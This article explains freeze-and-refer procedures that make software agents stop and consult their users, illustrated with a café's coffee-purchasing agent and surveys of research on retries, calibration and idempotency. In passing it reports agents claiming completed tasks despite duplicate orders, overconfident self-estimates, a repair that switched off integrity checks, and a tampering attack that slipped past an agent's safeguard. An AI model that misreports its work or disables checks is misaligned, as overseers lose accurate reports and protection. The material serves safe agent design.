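# Freeze-and-refer procedures for software agents: stopping on errors, asking the user, and limiting autonomy

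## What freeze-and-refer means and where the proposal comes from

A freeze-and-refer procedure makes a software agent stop when something goes wrong and report to the person or company it works for before continuing. During the *freeze*, the agent takes no actions with outside effects and keeps the record of its work so far. In the *referral*, it describes the problem and asks for a decision. Brian Subirana, a scholar of information systems, and Malcolm Bain, a lawyer, proposed the procedure in 2005 for shopping agents. They combined it with limits on the agent's autonomy that loosen as the agent learns, and suggested that the two together might reduce legal liability for the agent's mistakes.

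### A café company and its purchasing agent

Suppose a café company buys its coffee through a software agent. The agent normally orders 20 bags at 20 euros each, for a total of 400 euros, but it may spend up to 1,000 euros per order without approval. It could order 50 bags tomorrow and stay within its limit. A spending limit alone does nothing about the many orders that the company permits but that would still surprise its manager.

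An *agent* here is software that pursues a task for someone by choosing and carrying out actions without approval of each one. Older definitions are similar. *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999) starts from one by the computer scientist Pattie Maes, in which agents sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment and so achieve the goals their designers set. The paper contrasts agents with conventional software, which does nothing until somebody types or clicks. An online order form is conventional software, whereas the café's agent picks the day and the quantity itself. The café company is the agent's *user*, and whoever built or sold the agent is its *supplier*. To avoid confusion, the firm that sells the beans is called the roaster.

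A *run-time error* is a failure that occurs while the agent is working, such as the roaster's website refusing the login or a payment timing out. Heckman and Wobbrock give an example from the agents of the 1990s, which travelled between computers carrying a certificate of their user's identity. If the certificate expired while an agent was far from its home computer, the agent could cause unforeseen problems.

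An *unexpected state* is a condition of the agent or its surroundings that its instructions or checks did not allow for. Suppose the roaster starts selling by the pallet, so that a "20" in the quantity box now means 20 pallets. The website and login still work, and the order form accepts the number. This makes an unexpected state harder to catch than a run-time error, which usually comes with an error message. In *Error-Tolerant Agents*, Eiter, Mascardi and Subrahmanian complained that developers build agents largely on the optimistic assumption that they will be free of errors. They point to shared workspaces as one source of error, because other agents or people can change a workspace while the agent is using it.

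*Third-party interference* is a change to the agent, its data or its messages by someone who has no authority to make it, such as a stranger who rewrites the delivery address in the café's order. Heckman and Wobbrock give a worse example, in which a desktop agent tidies up old files. A hacker intercepts a command to delete one kind of file and changes it to delete everything, but the agent has a safeguard against that command and refuses it. The hacker then installs a program that also deletes everything, gives it the harmless name "save", and sends the agent a command to run it. The agent runs it and the files are gone. The safeguard could recognise a dangerous command but not a tampered one, so the agent treated the second attack as ordinary work.

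The last two terms are legal. *Attribution* is the rule that treats an agent's act as the act of its user, so when the agent orders 20 bags, the café company owes the 400 euros. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that in the United States a uniform law on electronic transactions can bind users in this way to contracts that no human oversaw, with an exception for some errors. An act is *non-repudiable* when a party cannot later deny or disown it, because of technical proof, legal effect or both. A digital signature on the café's order is technical proof that the order came from the café's system. If the order is for 200 bags, the signature is still excellent evidence that the agent sent it, but not that anybody at the café wanted 200 bags. The signature also does not settle whether the company must pay, which is a matter of legal effect.

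### The proposal of 2005

Subirana and Bain proposed freeze-and-refer in *Legal Programming* (Springer, 2005), a book about designing software so that it complies with the law from the start. They had already published a legal analysis of shopping agents and personal assistants in *E-commerce oriented software agents* (Bain and Subirana, 2003). Others were writing similar design advice. *Analysis of legal and technical implications of the use of software agents* (2003), from the Dutch foundation NLnet, describes a research project that set out to produce a "cookbook". It was meant to show designers how to code agents in a legally valid way, and to show lawyers and policy makers where existing law needed clarifying or new law was needed.

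The important difference between the book's three imaginary agents, A, B and C, is who starts a transaction. A person does with Agents A and B, while Agent C starts transactions itself. A person who starts a purchase can notice a strange price or a wrong quantity and stop, and courts can look at that person's act when deciding who agreed to what. With Agent C, the first person to see the order may well see it after the contract exists. A freeze puts a human decision back into the process, but only when something has gone wrong, so the proposal makes sense for Agent C and would add little to the other two.

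Shopping agents like Agent C already exist. The law firm CMS, in *AI shopping agents*, describes Amazon's "Buy for Me", which lets American customers buy from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon, and expects agents that complete a whole purchase with no human intervention. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) reports that Amazon and other companies are using lawsuits and technical barriers against consumers who shop through ChatGPT and other AI agents. In the middle of a purchase, a technical barrier could well be a refused login or a page that behaves oddly, so these disputes probably add to the run-time errors and unexpected states that shopping agents meet. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes who is responsible when a buying agent departs from its instructions as a largely untested question.

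The proposal is a single sentence on page 97 of the book, and it has four elements.

A freeze-and-refer procedure begins with triggers, the events that make the agent stop: run-time errors, unexpected states and third-party interference. These categories are too broad to implement directly. Software detects only what its checks cover, so "stop in an unexpected state" requires the programmer to think of as many odd states as possible and write checks for them. An agent that doesn't check the unit of sale, for example, will order its 20 pallets without detecting anything unusual.

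The agent must then both freeze and report. If the café's agent freezes and tells nobody, the order doesn't arrive and the cafés run out of coffee. If it reports the problem but carries on, it repeats the problem all weekend before the manager reads the report on Monday.

The third element is a pair of limits on the agent, one inside the other. Subirana and Bain wanted the agent to work within parameters that could widen as it learned, "within even wider fixed limits". The inner bound is an *adjustable limit*, which changes with experience. For the café, this is the 1,000 euros per order, which the company might raise after a year of sensible purchases. The *outer limit* is a higher figure that stays fixed however good the agent's orders are. A freeze takes effect once something has gone wrong, but the limits always apply, so they also cap the damage from mistakes that no trigger catches.

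The sentence ends with the aim, which is to reduce "certain liabilities", in particular for mistakes that the user cannot disown. The wording needs to be this modest because the procedure could reduce liability in two ways, and the second is a much larger claim that the sentence does not establish. First, the procedure could reduce the number of bad orders, since an agent that has stopped does not place any. This is plausible if the triggers are good. Second, it could improve the user's or the supplier's legal position over a bad order that went through anyway. For that, a court would have to be persuaded that having the procedure matters under, for example, the law of mistake or negligence.

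Subirana and Bain introduced freeze-and-refer with a "maybe", as one item in a list of design suggestions. They reported no test of it. They didn't describe an agent they had built this way, give a count of mistakes with and without the procedure, or cite a case in which a judge considered such a procedure.

Other suggestions in the same list bear directly on freeze-and-refer. One is that an agent should not enter into a contract when in doubt. This covers more cases than the freeze, since an agent can have grounds for doubt when nothing has failed, as with an order for 50 bags in a quiet week. Another is to store the agent's initial settings. This is close to necessary when the agent's limits change, because after two years of widening the company may have no other way to show what it authorised at the beginning and how much of the agent's present behaviour came later. A third is to keep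 evidence. The record that a frozen agent preserves helps the manager decide what to do next, and it may also help whoever has to work out, much later, what the agent did and why it stopped.

### The advice that came before it

Most parts of the freeze-and-refer proposal were older ideas. Carey Heckman of Stanford Law School and Jacob Wobbrock of Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program wrote their 1999 paper for designers worried about lawsuits. They argued that thoughtful design could remove much, perhaps most, of the legal risk.

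Heckman and Wobbrock's central advice is to let agents make only decisions governed by clear standards, and only after rigorous testing. They took the distinction between clear and fuzzy standards from the philosopher James Moor. People can apply a clear standard from objective facts alone, and their example is a rule to shut off the power if speed exceeds 120 kilometres an hour. A fuzzy standard needs justifications as well as facts, as in an instruction to buy a fabric if it will look attractive. People should keep decisions under fuzzy standards, along with every crucial decision and the choice of basic goals and values. By this test, the café can let its agent order 20 bags whenever stock falls below ten, but should decide for itself whether a new roast is worth trying.

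Heckman and Wobbrock based the distinction between clear and fuzzy standards partly on what agents could do in 1999, when no program could sensibly explain why a fabric was attractive. That reason is weaker now that shopping agents accept loosely worded requests of that sort. The stronger reason is that if the standard is clear, the user can tell afterwards whether the agent followed it, and a programmer can write a check that detects when it has not. Both are difficult with a fuzzy standard, which matters here because somebody has to write the check that triggers a freeze.

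They also advised that an agent should pass some requests back to its user. For example, when a travelling agent reaches a site that demands a password, it forwards the demand to its user and proceeds only if the user has access to that site and supplies the password. This is a simple form of referral, and they acknowledged that it gives up some autonomy in exchange for security. Two other mechanisms deal with agents that are out of sight. A recall mechanism brings the agent back at once on the user's order, and a time-out makes it destroy itself after a set period or after too long without contact. General Magic's Telescript, a commercial system of the time, already limited the lifespan of its agents. Destroying an agent is a cruder remedy than freezing it, since whatever the agent was working on may be lost too.

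Heckman and Wobbrock advised slowing down agents' learning, because an agent that adapts quickly can switch from one pattern of behaviour to another before anyone has looked. They wanted to preserve human oversight even if agents then ran below their maximum speed. They also wanted users to be able to understand what an agent can do and how it will decide. Where users cannot, Heckman and Wobbrock expected the law to hold the designer responsible for misconduct.

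The 2005 proposal adds a general condition for stopping. Heckman and Wobbrock's agent asks when it meets a particular kind of obstacle that the designer foresaw, a locked door, whereas Subirana and Bain's is supposed to stop at trouble in general. The 1999 paper comes close to this idea when it quotes a handbook on the need for mechanisms that detect "failures of reasoning or negotiation", but it doesn't turn the idea into a procedure. Heckman and Wobbrock also wanted the agent to change slowly as it learned, while Subirana and Bain were willing to give it more freedom with experience, provided that an outer limit stayed fixed. Neither pair tested their advice, and Heckman and Wobbrock described theirs as a few examples and said a definitive study was still to be done.

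### Retries, approvals and stop buttons

Several familiar mechanisms resemble freeze-and-refer closely enough to cause confusion, and a designer may well want some of them alongside it.

The most common response to a run-time error is automatic retry, in which the software repeats the failed action, often several times, without notifying anyone. This is fine for fetching a price list, but it can be expensive for a payment that timed out, because the first payment may have gone through. The agent then faces an *uncertain outcome*, in which it cannot tell whether its last action took effect, and a retry could leave the café with 40 bags and a bill for 800 euros. A freeze-and-refer procedure leaves that question to the user, but the agent can still retry harmless steps.

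Requiring the user to approve every action is safe in principle but tiresome in practice. Heckman and Wobbrock wanted users to acknowledge an agent's access to other computers, but conceded that asking each time was impractical for an agent that moves across many servers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision and sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator at one end to approver and then observer at the other. An agent with a freeze-and-refer procedure belongs towards the observer end. On a normal day the café's manager observes at most, and hears from the agent only when something triggers a check.

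An emergency stop, such as Heckman and Wobbrock's recall order, is a control that a human triggers. It works only if somebody notices the trouble in time, and a purchasing agent may place its orders at two in the morning. The agent's own checks trigger a freeze, so nobody needs to be awake. But someone who can tamper with the agent can bypass or disable those checks, as the case of the harmless-looking "save" program shows. A human can still use an emergency stop on that agent, provided the stop does not run through the same software.

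## Choosing which events should stop the agent

Subirana and Bain's three triggers (run-time errors, unexpected states and third-party interference) identify the source of a problem, but the programmer who writes the agent's checks needs to know what the agent should do next. Two run-time errors can call for opposite responses. For example, after an error the agent can safely fetch a price list again, but it can't safely repeat a payment.

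### Seven kinds of event

The agent's first response can be to retry the step, apply a correction that its programmer wrote in advance (such as logging in again when a session expires), or freeze and refer.

| Kind of event | Example | How to detect it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing fault | The price list doesn't load | A time-out or "busy" reply to a request that only reads information | Retry a few times with growing pauses, then freeze |
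| Permanent refusal | The bank declines the card, or the website demands proof that the visitor is human | A refusal code, or the same result after every retry | Don't retry. Use an alternative that the user approved in advance, or freeze |
| Uncertain outcome | A payment times out after the agent sent it | No confirmation of a request that changes something | Look up the order or payment, and freeze if that doesn't settle it |
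| Broken assumption about state | A "20" in the quantity box now means 20 pallets | Checks on the unit of sale, address and total before and after each action | Read the page again. Repair if a known correction fits, otherwise freeze |
| Sign of interference | The delivery address has changed and nobody at the company changed it | A failed signature, or a new setting with no matching entry in the log | Freeze at once, with no retry and no repair |
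| Doubt about the user's intention | An order for 50 bags in a quiet week | Comparison with past orders, or an instruction with two plausible readings | Weigh the cost of asking against the likely loss |
| Limit reached | An order of 1,040 euros against a limit of 1,000 | Comparison with the limit before the order goes out | Freeze and refer |

The same error message can belong in different rows, depending on what the agent was doing. A time-out is a passing fault if the agent was reading a price, but an uncertain outcome if it was making a payment. The programmer should therefore base the response on the action that failed as well as the error code.

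A limit is the easiest trigger to program, but the agent should compare it with the total on the checkout page, not with its own estimate. Suppose an agent wants 20 bags of coffee and enters a quantity of 20, but the roaster sells by the pallet, and each pallet holds 40 bags. Using its stored price of 20 euros a bag, the agent estimates 400 euros, well within its limit, while the checkout total is 16,000 euros.

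Signs of interference are harder to detect, and they often have innocent causes, such as a manager who changed an address and forgot to log it. The agent should still stop without attempting a repair, because it could overwrite evidence, and whoever changed the address may also have changed the agent's record of the correct one.

### Expected failures and bugs

A distinction from programming helps explain why an agent should repair some faults and freeze at others that look no worse. In *The Error Model* (2016), Joe Duffy, who worked on Microsoft's experimental operating system Midori, separates recoverable errors from bugs. A recoverable error occurs when a program checks its surroundings and finds that it can't proceed, perhaps because the connection has dropped or a visitor has entered invalid data in a form. This happens to well-written programs too, so the developer plans for it. The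 program can tell the user, retry or give up on the operation.

A bug is an error that the developer didn't expect. It often shows up as a broken *invariant*, a condition that should always hold if the program is correct. In the café's agent, one invariant is that the order total equals the sum of its lines. If the lines add up to 800 euros but the total is 400, the fault is in the agent, not in an outside problem such as a busy website.

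Duffy points out that a program may run for some time before the side effects of a bug become visible, and by then all the data that the faulty code could reach is suspect. His example is a banking routine that should round numbers down but starts rounding them up. An agent that corrects its 400-euro total to 800 has fixed only the error it detected, and the same fault may also have altered the delivery address or last week's order.

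When a process hit a bug, Midori ended the whole process at once, without running any more of its code, instead of trying to recover. Duffy's team called this abandonment. This was practical because Midori divided its work among many small, isolated processes and regularly saved important data, so it could restart the processes that failed.

A freeze applies the same reasoning to an agent, with two differences. Midori discarded the failed process's memory, whereas a frozen agent keeps its record because somebody needs it to make a decision. A restart also repairs less for a purchasing agent. Duffy concedes that a bug can also corrupt stored data, which ending the process does not fix. The café's agent leaves orders and payments in other companies' systems, which remain after a restart.

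One could object that the distinction suits conventional programs better than agents built on language models. In a conventional program, an unexpected condition is one that nobody wrote instructions for. A language model can respond sensibly to an unfamiliar error message even if no programmer prepared a response, so an unexpected condition is no longer necessarily unrecoverable.

### Letting a model repair the fault

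*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can do this. Its benchmark, HealBench, contains 265 run-time errors from 18 real software projects. When a program crashes, the benchmark pauses it. The model can read the source code and inspect the program's live data, and then either submit code that changes the data so that the program can continue, or re-raise the original error and let the program fail. The benchmark excludes errors caused by the program's environment, such as missing files and refused permissions, and keeps errors that came from a known fault in the code. HealBench therefore mostly tests how models handle what Duffy would call bugs.

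Four repair systems were each tested with three models, once per error. The best combination, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6-Terra, got 101 programs (38.1%) to finish the interrupted operation, and 76 of them (28.7% of all cases) then passed their test. In the other 25, the repair removed the error message but left a wrong result. Healer, a system built specifically for such repairs, did worse with the same model. It got 78 programs to finish the operation, and 33 of those failed the test.

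For a purchasing agent, those 25 and 33 cases are worse than a crash. A crash at least stops the order.

Repairs that passed the test could also be unsafe. In one case, the image library Pillow had stopped at a damaged file, and the repair switched on a global setting that allows incomplete images. The program continued, but the setting also disabled some later checks on whether images were intact. The café's agent would be making a similar repair if it switched off the check on the unit of sale to get a stuck order through.

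Tan and colleagues built HealGuard to find such cases. It traces whether data changed by a repair could affect operations that the developers have marked as protected, such as deleting a file or running a security check. It flagged 95 (17.4%) of the 545 repairs that had passed their tests. In a separate trial on 342 unsafe and 342 safe repairs, it blocked all the unsafe ones, but also 234 of the safe ones. The researchers accept this many false alarms because wrongly blocking a repair only brings back the original error. The trial used simulated cases built from templates, with provisional labels, so HealGuard may miss some unsafe repairs in live use.

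HealBench's results don't show whether the models re-raised the error when they should have, because the count of re-raised errors also includes invalid replies and attempts that ran out of budget.

Tan and colleagues note that a failed repair can leave behind changed data and outside effects, and that re-raising the error does not undo them. An agent that tries a repair first and freezes only if it fails can therefore refer a situation to the user that it has already made messier. A reasonable rule is to allow improvised repairs while the agent is only gathering information, in an isolated copy if possible, and to freeze when the fault could affect an order, a payment or one of the agent's own checks.

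### Failures with no error message

Every case in HealBench starts with a crash, so the agent at least has an error to respond to. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate websites, desktop programs and phone apps by clicking and typing. They collected failures in which the agent's picture of the screen no longer matched the actual screen. They started from about 2,000 issue reports on 40 open-source applications and ran 62 tasks 20 times each to reproduce the unresolved ones. These runs and the developers' records of fixed problems confirmed 99 defects. They then searched the other applications for the same mistakes and arrived at 335 confirmed failures.

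Of these, 86.6% involved incorrect behaviour, and 119, more than a third, did so without any signal that would have stopped the agent. In one example, an agent had to send a greeting over WhatsApp. It typed the message correctly and clicked where the send button was, but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

An agent that freezes only on error messages would have carried on through all 119 of these failures. Shao and colleagues sorted the failures into 11 patterns, which are a good guide to the checks such an agent lacks.

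The most common pattern, found in 26 of the 40 applications, was a missing check on progress. One agent opened a menu and took a screenshot, which closed the menu, and it repeated these steps indefinitely. A counter that freezes the agent after the same action has produced the same screen three times would have caught this. In 13 applications, agents acted before the conditions for the action were in place, such as by typing into a field that wasn't active. In 23, they kept using a session or window that had ended, or mishandled its failure in some other way. In eight, tools reported success before the screen had changed, or made similar timing errors. For a purchase, the agent should look for the order in the roaster's order history instead of trusting the tool's response to the click.

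Only two applications mishandled security barriers. In one, an agent searching for cakes met a CAPTCHA, treated it as an ordinary page and kept clicking until it ran out of steps. A CAPTCHA is a permanent refusal, so retrying only wastes effort or perhaps gets the account blocked.

Triggers can also stop an agent by mistake. Another agent pressed the Escape key to close a failed dialog box, and the program treated the key press as the user's stop command and ended the run. A log of which component or person caused each event would have prevented this.

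These figures describe how widespread each defect is among applications, since the researchers searched for repeats. They don't show how often an agent fails in a day's work. None of the 11 patterns is deliberate tampering, so the study is of little help in detecting it.

Shao and colleagues also built a tool, MalvaGuard, that reads an application's source code before release and reports missing checks. On 20 further applications with 112 known defects, it found 86 of them and raised 64 false alarms. It missed every mishandled security barrier, because those defects depend on what a website does while the agent is running. A supplier could use such a tool to find many missing triggers cheaply, but would still have to test the agent on live pages.

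### A rule for when to stop

Some rows of the table leave room for judgement. The order for 50 bags in a quiet week may be a mistake or may be for a festival, and a manager who gets a referral about every small oddity will soon regret buying the agent. The decision depends on four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that going on is a mistake.
- *L* is the loss if it is.
- *d* is the share of such mistakes that the user would catch if asked.
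- *R* is the cost of a referral, including the delay.

If the agent goes on, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it freezes, the company pays *R* every time, and still suffers the mistakes that the user fails to catch, which cost *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average. Freezing is cheaper when

*R* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *q* × *L*

and this simplifies to

*q* × *d* × *L* > *R*.

Dividing by *d* × *L* gives the threshold: the agent should freeze when *q* is above *R* / (*d* × *L*).

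Suppose a referral costs the café company 4 euros, counting a few minutes of the manager's time and a short delay, and the manager would catch 80% of mistakes.

| Possible mistake | Loss | Freeze if the chance of a mistake exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A small overcharge | 10 euros | 50% |
| A duplicate order of 20 bags | 400 euros | 1.25% |
| 20 pallets instead of 20 bags | 16,000 euros | about 0.03% |

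For losses below 5 euros the threshold is above 100%, so the agent should never ask.

The thresholds are lower than most people would guess, and they imply many false alarms. At the 1.25% threshold, the manager answers 80 referrals for every duplicate order. Those referrals cost 320 euros in total, which equals the company's average saving, because the manager catches 80% of duplicate orders and each one caught saves 400 euros. For the pallets, the company breaks even at 3,200 referrals per mistake, which is too many for a manager to read carefully. When a mistake is that rare and expensive, a fixed check on the unit of sale is a better safeguard than asking the manager.

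Delay can change whether the agent should stop. If the cafés are about to run out of coffee and waiting until morning would cost 60 euros in lost sales, *R* rises from 4 to 64 euros, and the threshold for the duplicate order rises from 1.25% to 20%.

The rule assumes that the agent asks before the harm is done, that a mistake the user catches costs nothing beyond the referral, and that the user never rejects a good order by mistake. It also counts one euro of loss the same whether the total is 10 euros or 16,000, which is wrong for a company that a 16,000-euro bill would ruin. It assumes that the company bears both the loss and the cost of the referral, but a supplier that sets the threshold may be more interested in selling an agent that rarely interrupts. The assumption that *d* stays the same however often the agent asks is probably the weakest. The value of 80% is only an illustration,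 and the section on reporting to the user covers how well users catch mistakes in practice. The inequality has the same form as a well-known legal test for negligence.

It is also easy to confuse *q* with the reliability of the check that raised the alarm. Suppose a check performs as HealGuard did in its trial, catching every bad order but also stopping 68% of the good ones. If one order in 100 is bad, then out of 10,000 orders the check stops all 100 bad ones and about 6,770 good ones. The chance of a mistake after an alarm is therefore about 1.5%, hardly more than the 1% before it. That is just enough to justify a freeze when the possible loss is 400 euros, but far too little when it is 10 euros.

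### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The stopping rule compares going on with asking, but an agent can also drop the matter. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for choosing among all three. He worked it out while building LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, and used the estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or go ahead.

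Horvitz assigns a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. Acting is worth more if the user wants the service than if they don't, while doing nothing is worth less because the user goes without help. The expected value of each option is the average of its two values, weighted by the probability that the user wants the service. If acting and doing nothing are the only options, they have equal expected value when that probability is *C* / (*C* + *B*), where *C* is the harm from an unwanted action and *B* is the benefit from a wanted one, both compared with doing nothing.

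Asking the user is a third option, usually better than taking an unwanted action and worse than taking a wanted one. There are then typically two thresholds for the chance that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The stopping rule given earlier is Horvitz's upper threshold, expressed as the chance that the action is a mistake instead of the chance that the user wants it.

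His lower threshold matters for optional purchases. Suppose the roaster offers a discount on extra bags that would save the café company 3 euros, but the company would lose 100 euros if the bags went stale. A referral costs 4 euros, which is more than the discount could save, so the agent should never ask about the offer. It should buy the bags if the chance of them going stale is below about 3%, and otherwise let the offer pass without mentioning it. The regular order is different because the cafés would run out of coffee without it.

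In Horvitz's framework, the thresholds also change with circumstances. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. Users of LookOut could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Setting them directly would suit the café's manager, who can't easily put a number on *d* but could ask to be told about any order with more than a 1% chance of being a duplicate.

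LookOut differs from freeze-and-refer mainly in what happens when nobody answers. It waited a while and then withdrew its offer, which did little harm, whereas a purchasing agent that freezes may leave a payment half-finished.

### Where the probability comes from

LookOut got its probability from a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from its user's actions. An agent built on a language model can get a probability without training a classifier, by prompting the model for one. This works only if the model's answers are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the actions it rates as 90% likely to succeed do succeed.

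Without special training or correction, models' estimates of whether their work is correct are generally unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks and had a second copy of each model estimate whether the finished work was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that used the GPT-5.2-Codex estimate in its stopping rule would put the chance of a mistake at 27%, when it was really 65%.

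Newer models also overestimate their chance of success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate this chance before they started on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading model whose weights are public, was too optimistic by 13 and 15 percentage points on the two sets, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, both models estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

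A simple correction would be enough if a model were always too optimistic by the same amount, but it can't improve the model's ability to tell good work from bad. Kaddour and colleagues tried one on GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, and it removed nearly all of the average error. However, given one success and one failure at random, the original estimates ranked the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The corrected estimates cluster around the true average of 35%, so an agent that used them in the stopping rule would freeze on nearly every task or on almost none, depending on the loss.

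Doubts that arose during the work were no better at predicting failure. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, Claude's confidence fell in 97% of tasks and GPT's in 71%. It fell about as much in tasks that succeeded as in those that failed, so a trigger based on falling confidence would have stopped both. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, brought its estimates closer to reality. For Claude, it also seemed to improve the ranking from 55% to 64%, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

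Training can help a model predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its stated confidence matches how its tasks turn out. The trained model became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. That would help a company decide which kinds of order to keep away from the agent, but it would help less with deciding whether a particular order has gone wrong, which is usually the question in a freeze. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute a probability from signals collected over the agent's whole run rather than from the model's overall verdict. They report better results than existing methods on eight benchmarks.

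None of these studies involved purchases, so a company would have to check any such estimate against its own orders. For common events, it can count past outcomes instead of asking a model for an estimate. If the café company and other users of the same agent have records of 200 payments that timed out, and 30 of those had actually gone through, then the chance that a repeat would pay twice is about 15%, far above the 1.25% threshold.

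Counting past mistakes is an impractical way to estimate the risk of rare ones. To be reasonably confident that the chance of a pallet-sized mistake is below 0.03%, the company would need nearly 10,000 orders without one, which would take about 190 years at one order a week.

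## Halting without leaving damage, and resuming

Stopping an agent can itself do damage, because by the time a trigger fires, other companies may already be acting on what the agent has started. Suppose the café company's agent buys its usual 20 bags for 400 euros in five steps. It reserves the stock, charges the card, places the order, books the delivery and records the purchase in the company's accounts. The first two steps succeed, but the roaster's website times out during the third.

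| Step | State at the time-out | What remains if the agent simply stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve stock | Done | The roaster holds 20 bags that it can't sell to anyone else |
| 2. Charge the card | Done | The café company has paid 400 euros |
| 3. Place the order | Unknown | Either an unconfirmed order exists, or the company has paid for nothing |
| 4. Book delivery | Not started | Any coffee on order stays in the warehouse |
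| 5. Record the purchase | Not started | The accounts show no order, so the agent may buy the same coffee again tomorrow |

Engineers who design dangerous machines plan for a *safe state*, a condition the machine can enter after a failure without hurting anyone. For a power saw, the safe state is usually off. A purchase has no single safe state. After step one, the agent can stop and do nothing, because the reservation will probably lapse by itself. If the agent does nothing after step two, the company has spent 400 euros and may not receive the coffee.

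The agent should at least be *fail-stop*. A fail-stop component halts when it fails rather than continuing with wrong results, other components can detect that it has halted, and whatever it had saved stays readable. Midori did a version of this by ending a process as soon as it hit a bug. However, fail-stop behaviour covers only the agent, so if the agent has already sent its order, the roaster's website may process that order an hour after the agent has halted.

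To freeze safely after the time-out, the agent should do the following:

1. Send nothing new. This also rules out automatic retries by the software underneath the agent, and any other actions that it is running at the same time.
2. Find out what took effect, using only requests that read information.
3. Save a *checkpoint*, a record from which it can later continue. This should list each request with its exact contents, time and reply, and mark step three as "sent, outcome unknown". The agent should also save its intention to send a request before sending it, since a crash just afterwards would otherwise leave no trace.
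4. Hold, finish or undo. Holding means leaving everything as it is until the user decides.

Finishing interrupted work and undoing it both involve new actions with outside effects, so the agent should ask before doing either unless the user approved that specific step in advance. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, requires separate authorisation for any action that undoes an earlier one.

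### Finding out what took effect

After the time-out, the order may never have reached the roaster, may have gone through with only the confirmation lost, or may still be on its way. If the agent finds the order in the roaster's order history, it knows the order went through. If the order isn't there, the agent can't tell whether it was lost or is still on its way.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action when they retry after a fault. The study ran nine models through 25,930 episodes in Limbo, a sandbox of six simulated services such as billing and email. It injected faults into the agents' requests and recorded what happened in a ledger. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the leading models created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. Weaker models created one in 18%.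 When the first request was still on its way, even the leading models created duplicates in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. A trigger that depends on the agent noticing its own duplicates would therefore miss most duplicates.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose the agent always places the order within time *T* if the first request is lost, and a new order takes up to *λ* to appear in the order history. The agent must then send a second request by time *T*. If the first request is only delayed, and takes longer than *T* + *λ* to go through, the agent sees the same time-out and empty history, so it still sends a second request and the café gets 40 bags.

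Waiting helps only if the roaster guarantees to process or drop every request within some time *Δ*. The agent can then wait for *Δ* + *λ*, check again and trust the answer. Li notes that few services publish such a guarantee. In one set of tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and even waiting an hour per episode prevented fewer duplicates than the keys described below.

The proof assumes that the agent has to finish the job. A freeze-and-refer agent doesn't have to, so it can leave the order alone and refer the problem to the manager. She learns nothing new by looking at the same empty order history, but she can phone the roaster. Limbo's simulated human operator could inspect the true outcome of every failed request, which most café managers can't do.

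### Making a repeated request count once

An *idempotency key* is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. If the agent sends its order twice with the same key, the roaster's system places one order and returns the original result both times. The agent can safely repeat the request until it gets an answer, whether the first request was lost, completed or late.

When Li changed the sandbox so that every action accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either omitted the key from its first attempt or changed it for the second. *RetryBench* (2026), a later test of how models handle retries, cites two more of Li's results. GPT-6 Astra duplicated late requests in 25% of episodes, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a better model reduces the problem but doesn't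 remove it. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

The program that runs the agent should therefore create the key before the first attempt and save it in the checkpoint. The key has to be unique to each purchase. A key computed only from "20 bags, 20 euros each, usual address" would be the same every week, and the roaster's system could treat next Monday's order as a repeat and ignore it.

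Keys can also expire. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that a key protects a retry only while the service still honours it. A freeze may last longer than that. If the agent stops on Friday evening and its key is valid for 24 hours, a retry that would have been safe that night could place a second order on Monday.

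### Undoing the steps already taken

The usual method for undoing a half-finished series of steps comes from database research. A long transaction can hold database resources and delay shorter transactions. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, that can interleave with other work. The database system guarantees that either all the smaller transactions succeed or *compensating transactions* run to amend the part already done.

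*Accompanist* (2026), a system for writing programs that run across several services, applies this to a purchase. One service reserves the product and another takes the payment. If the payment fails, the first service puts the product back into stock. The café's agent would need a compensating action for each of its steps: cancel the order, refund the card and release the reservation, in that order.

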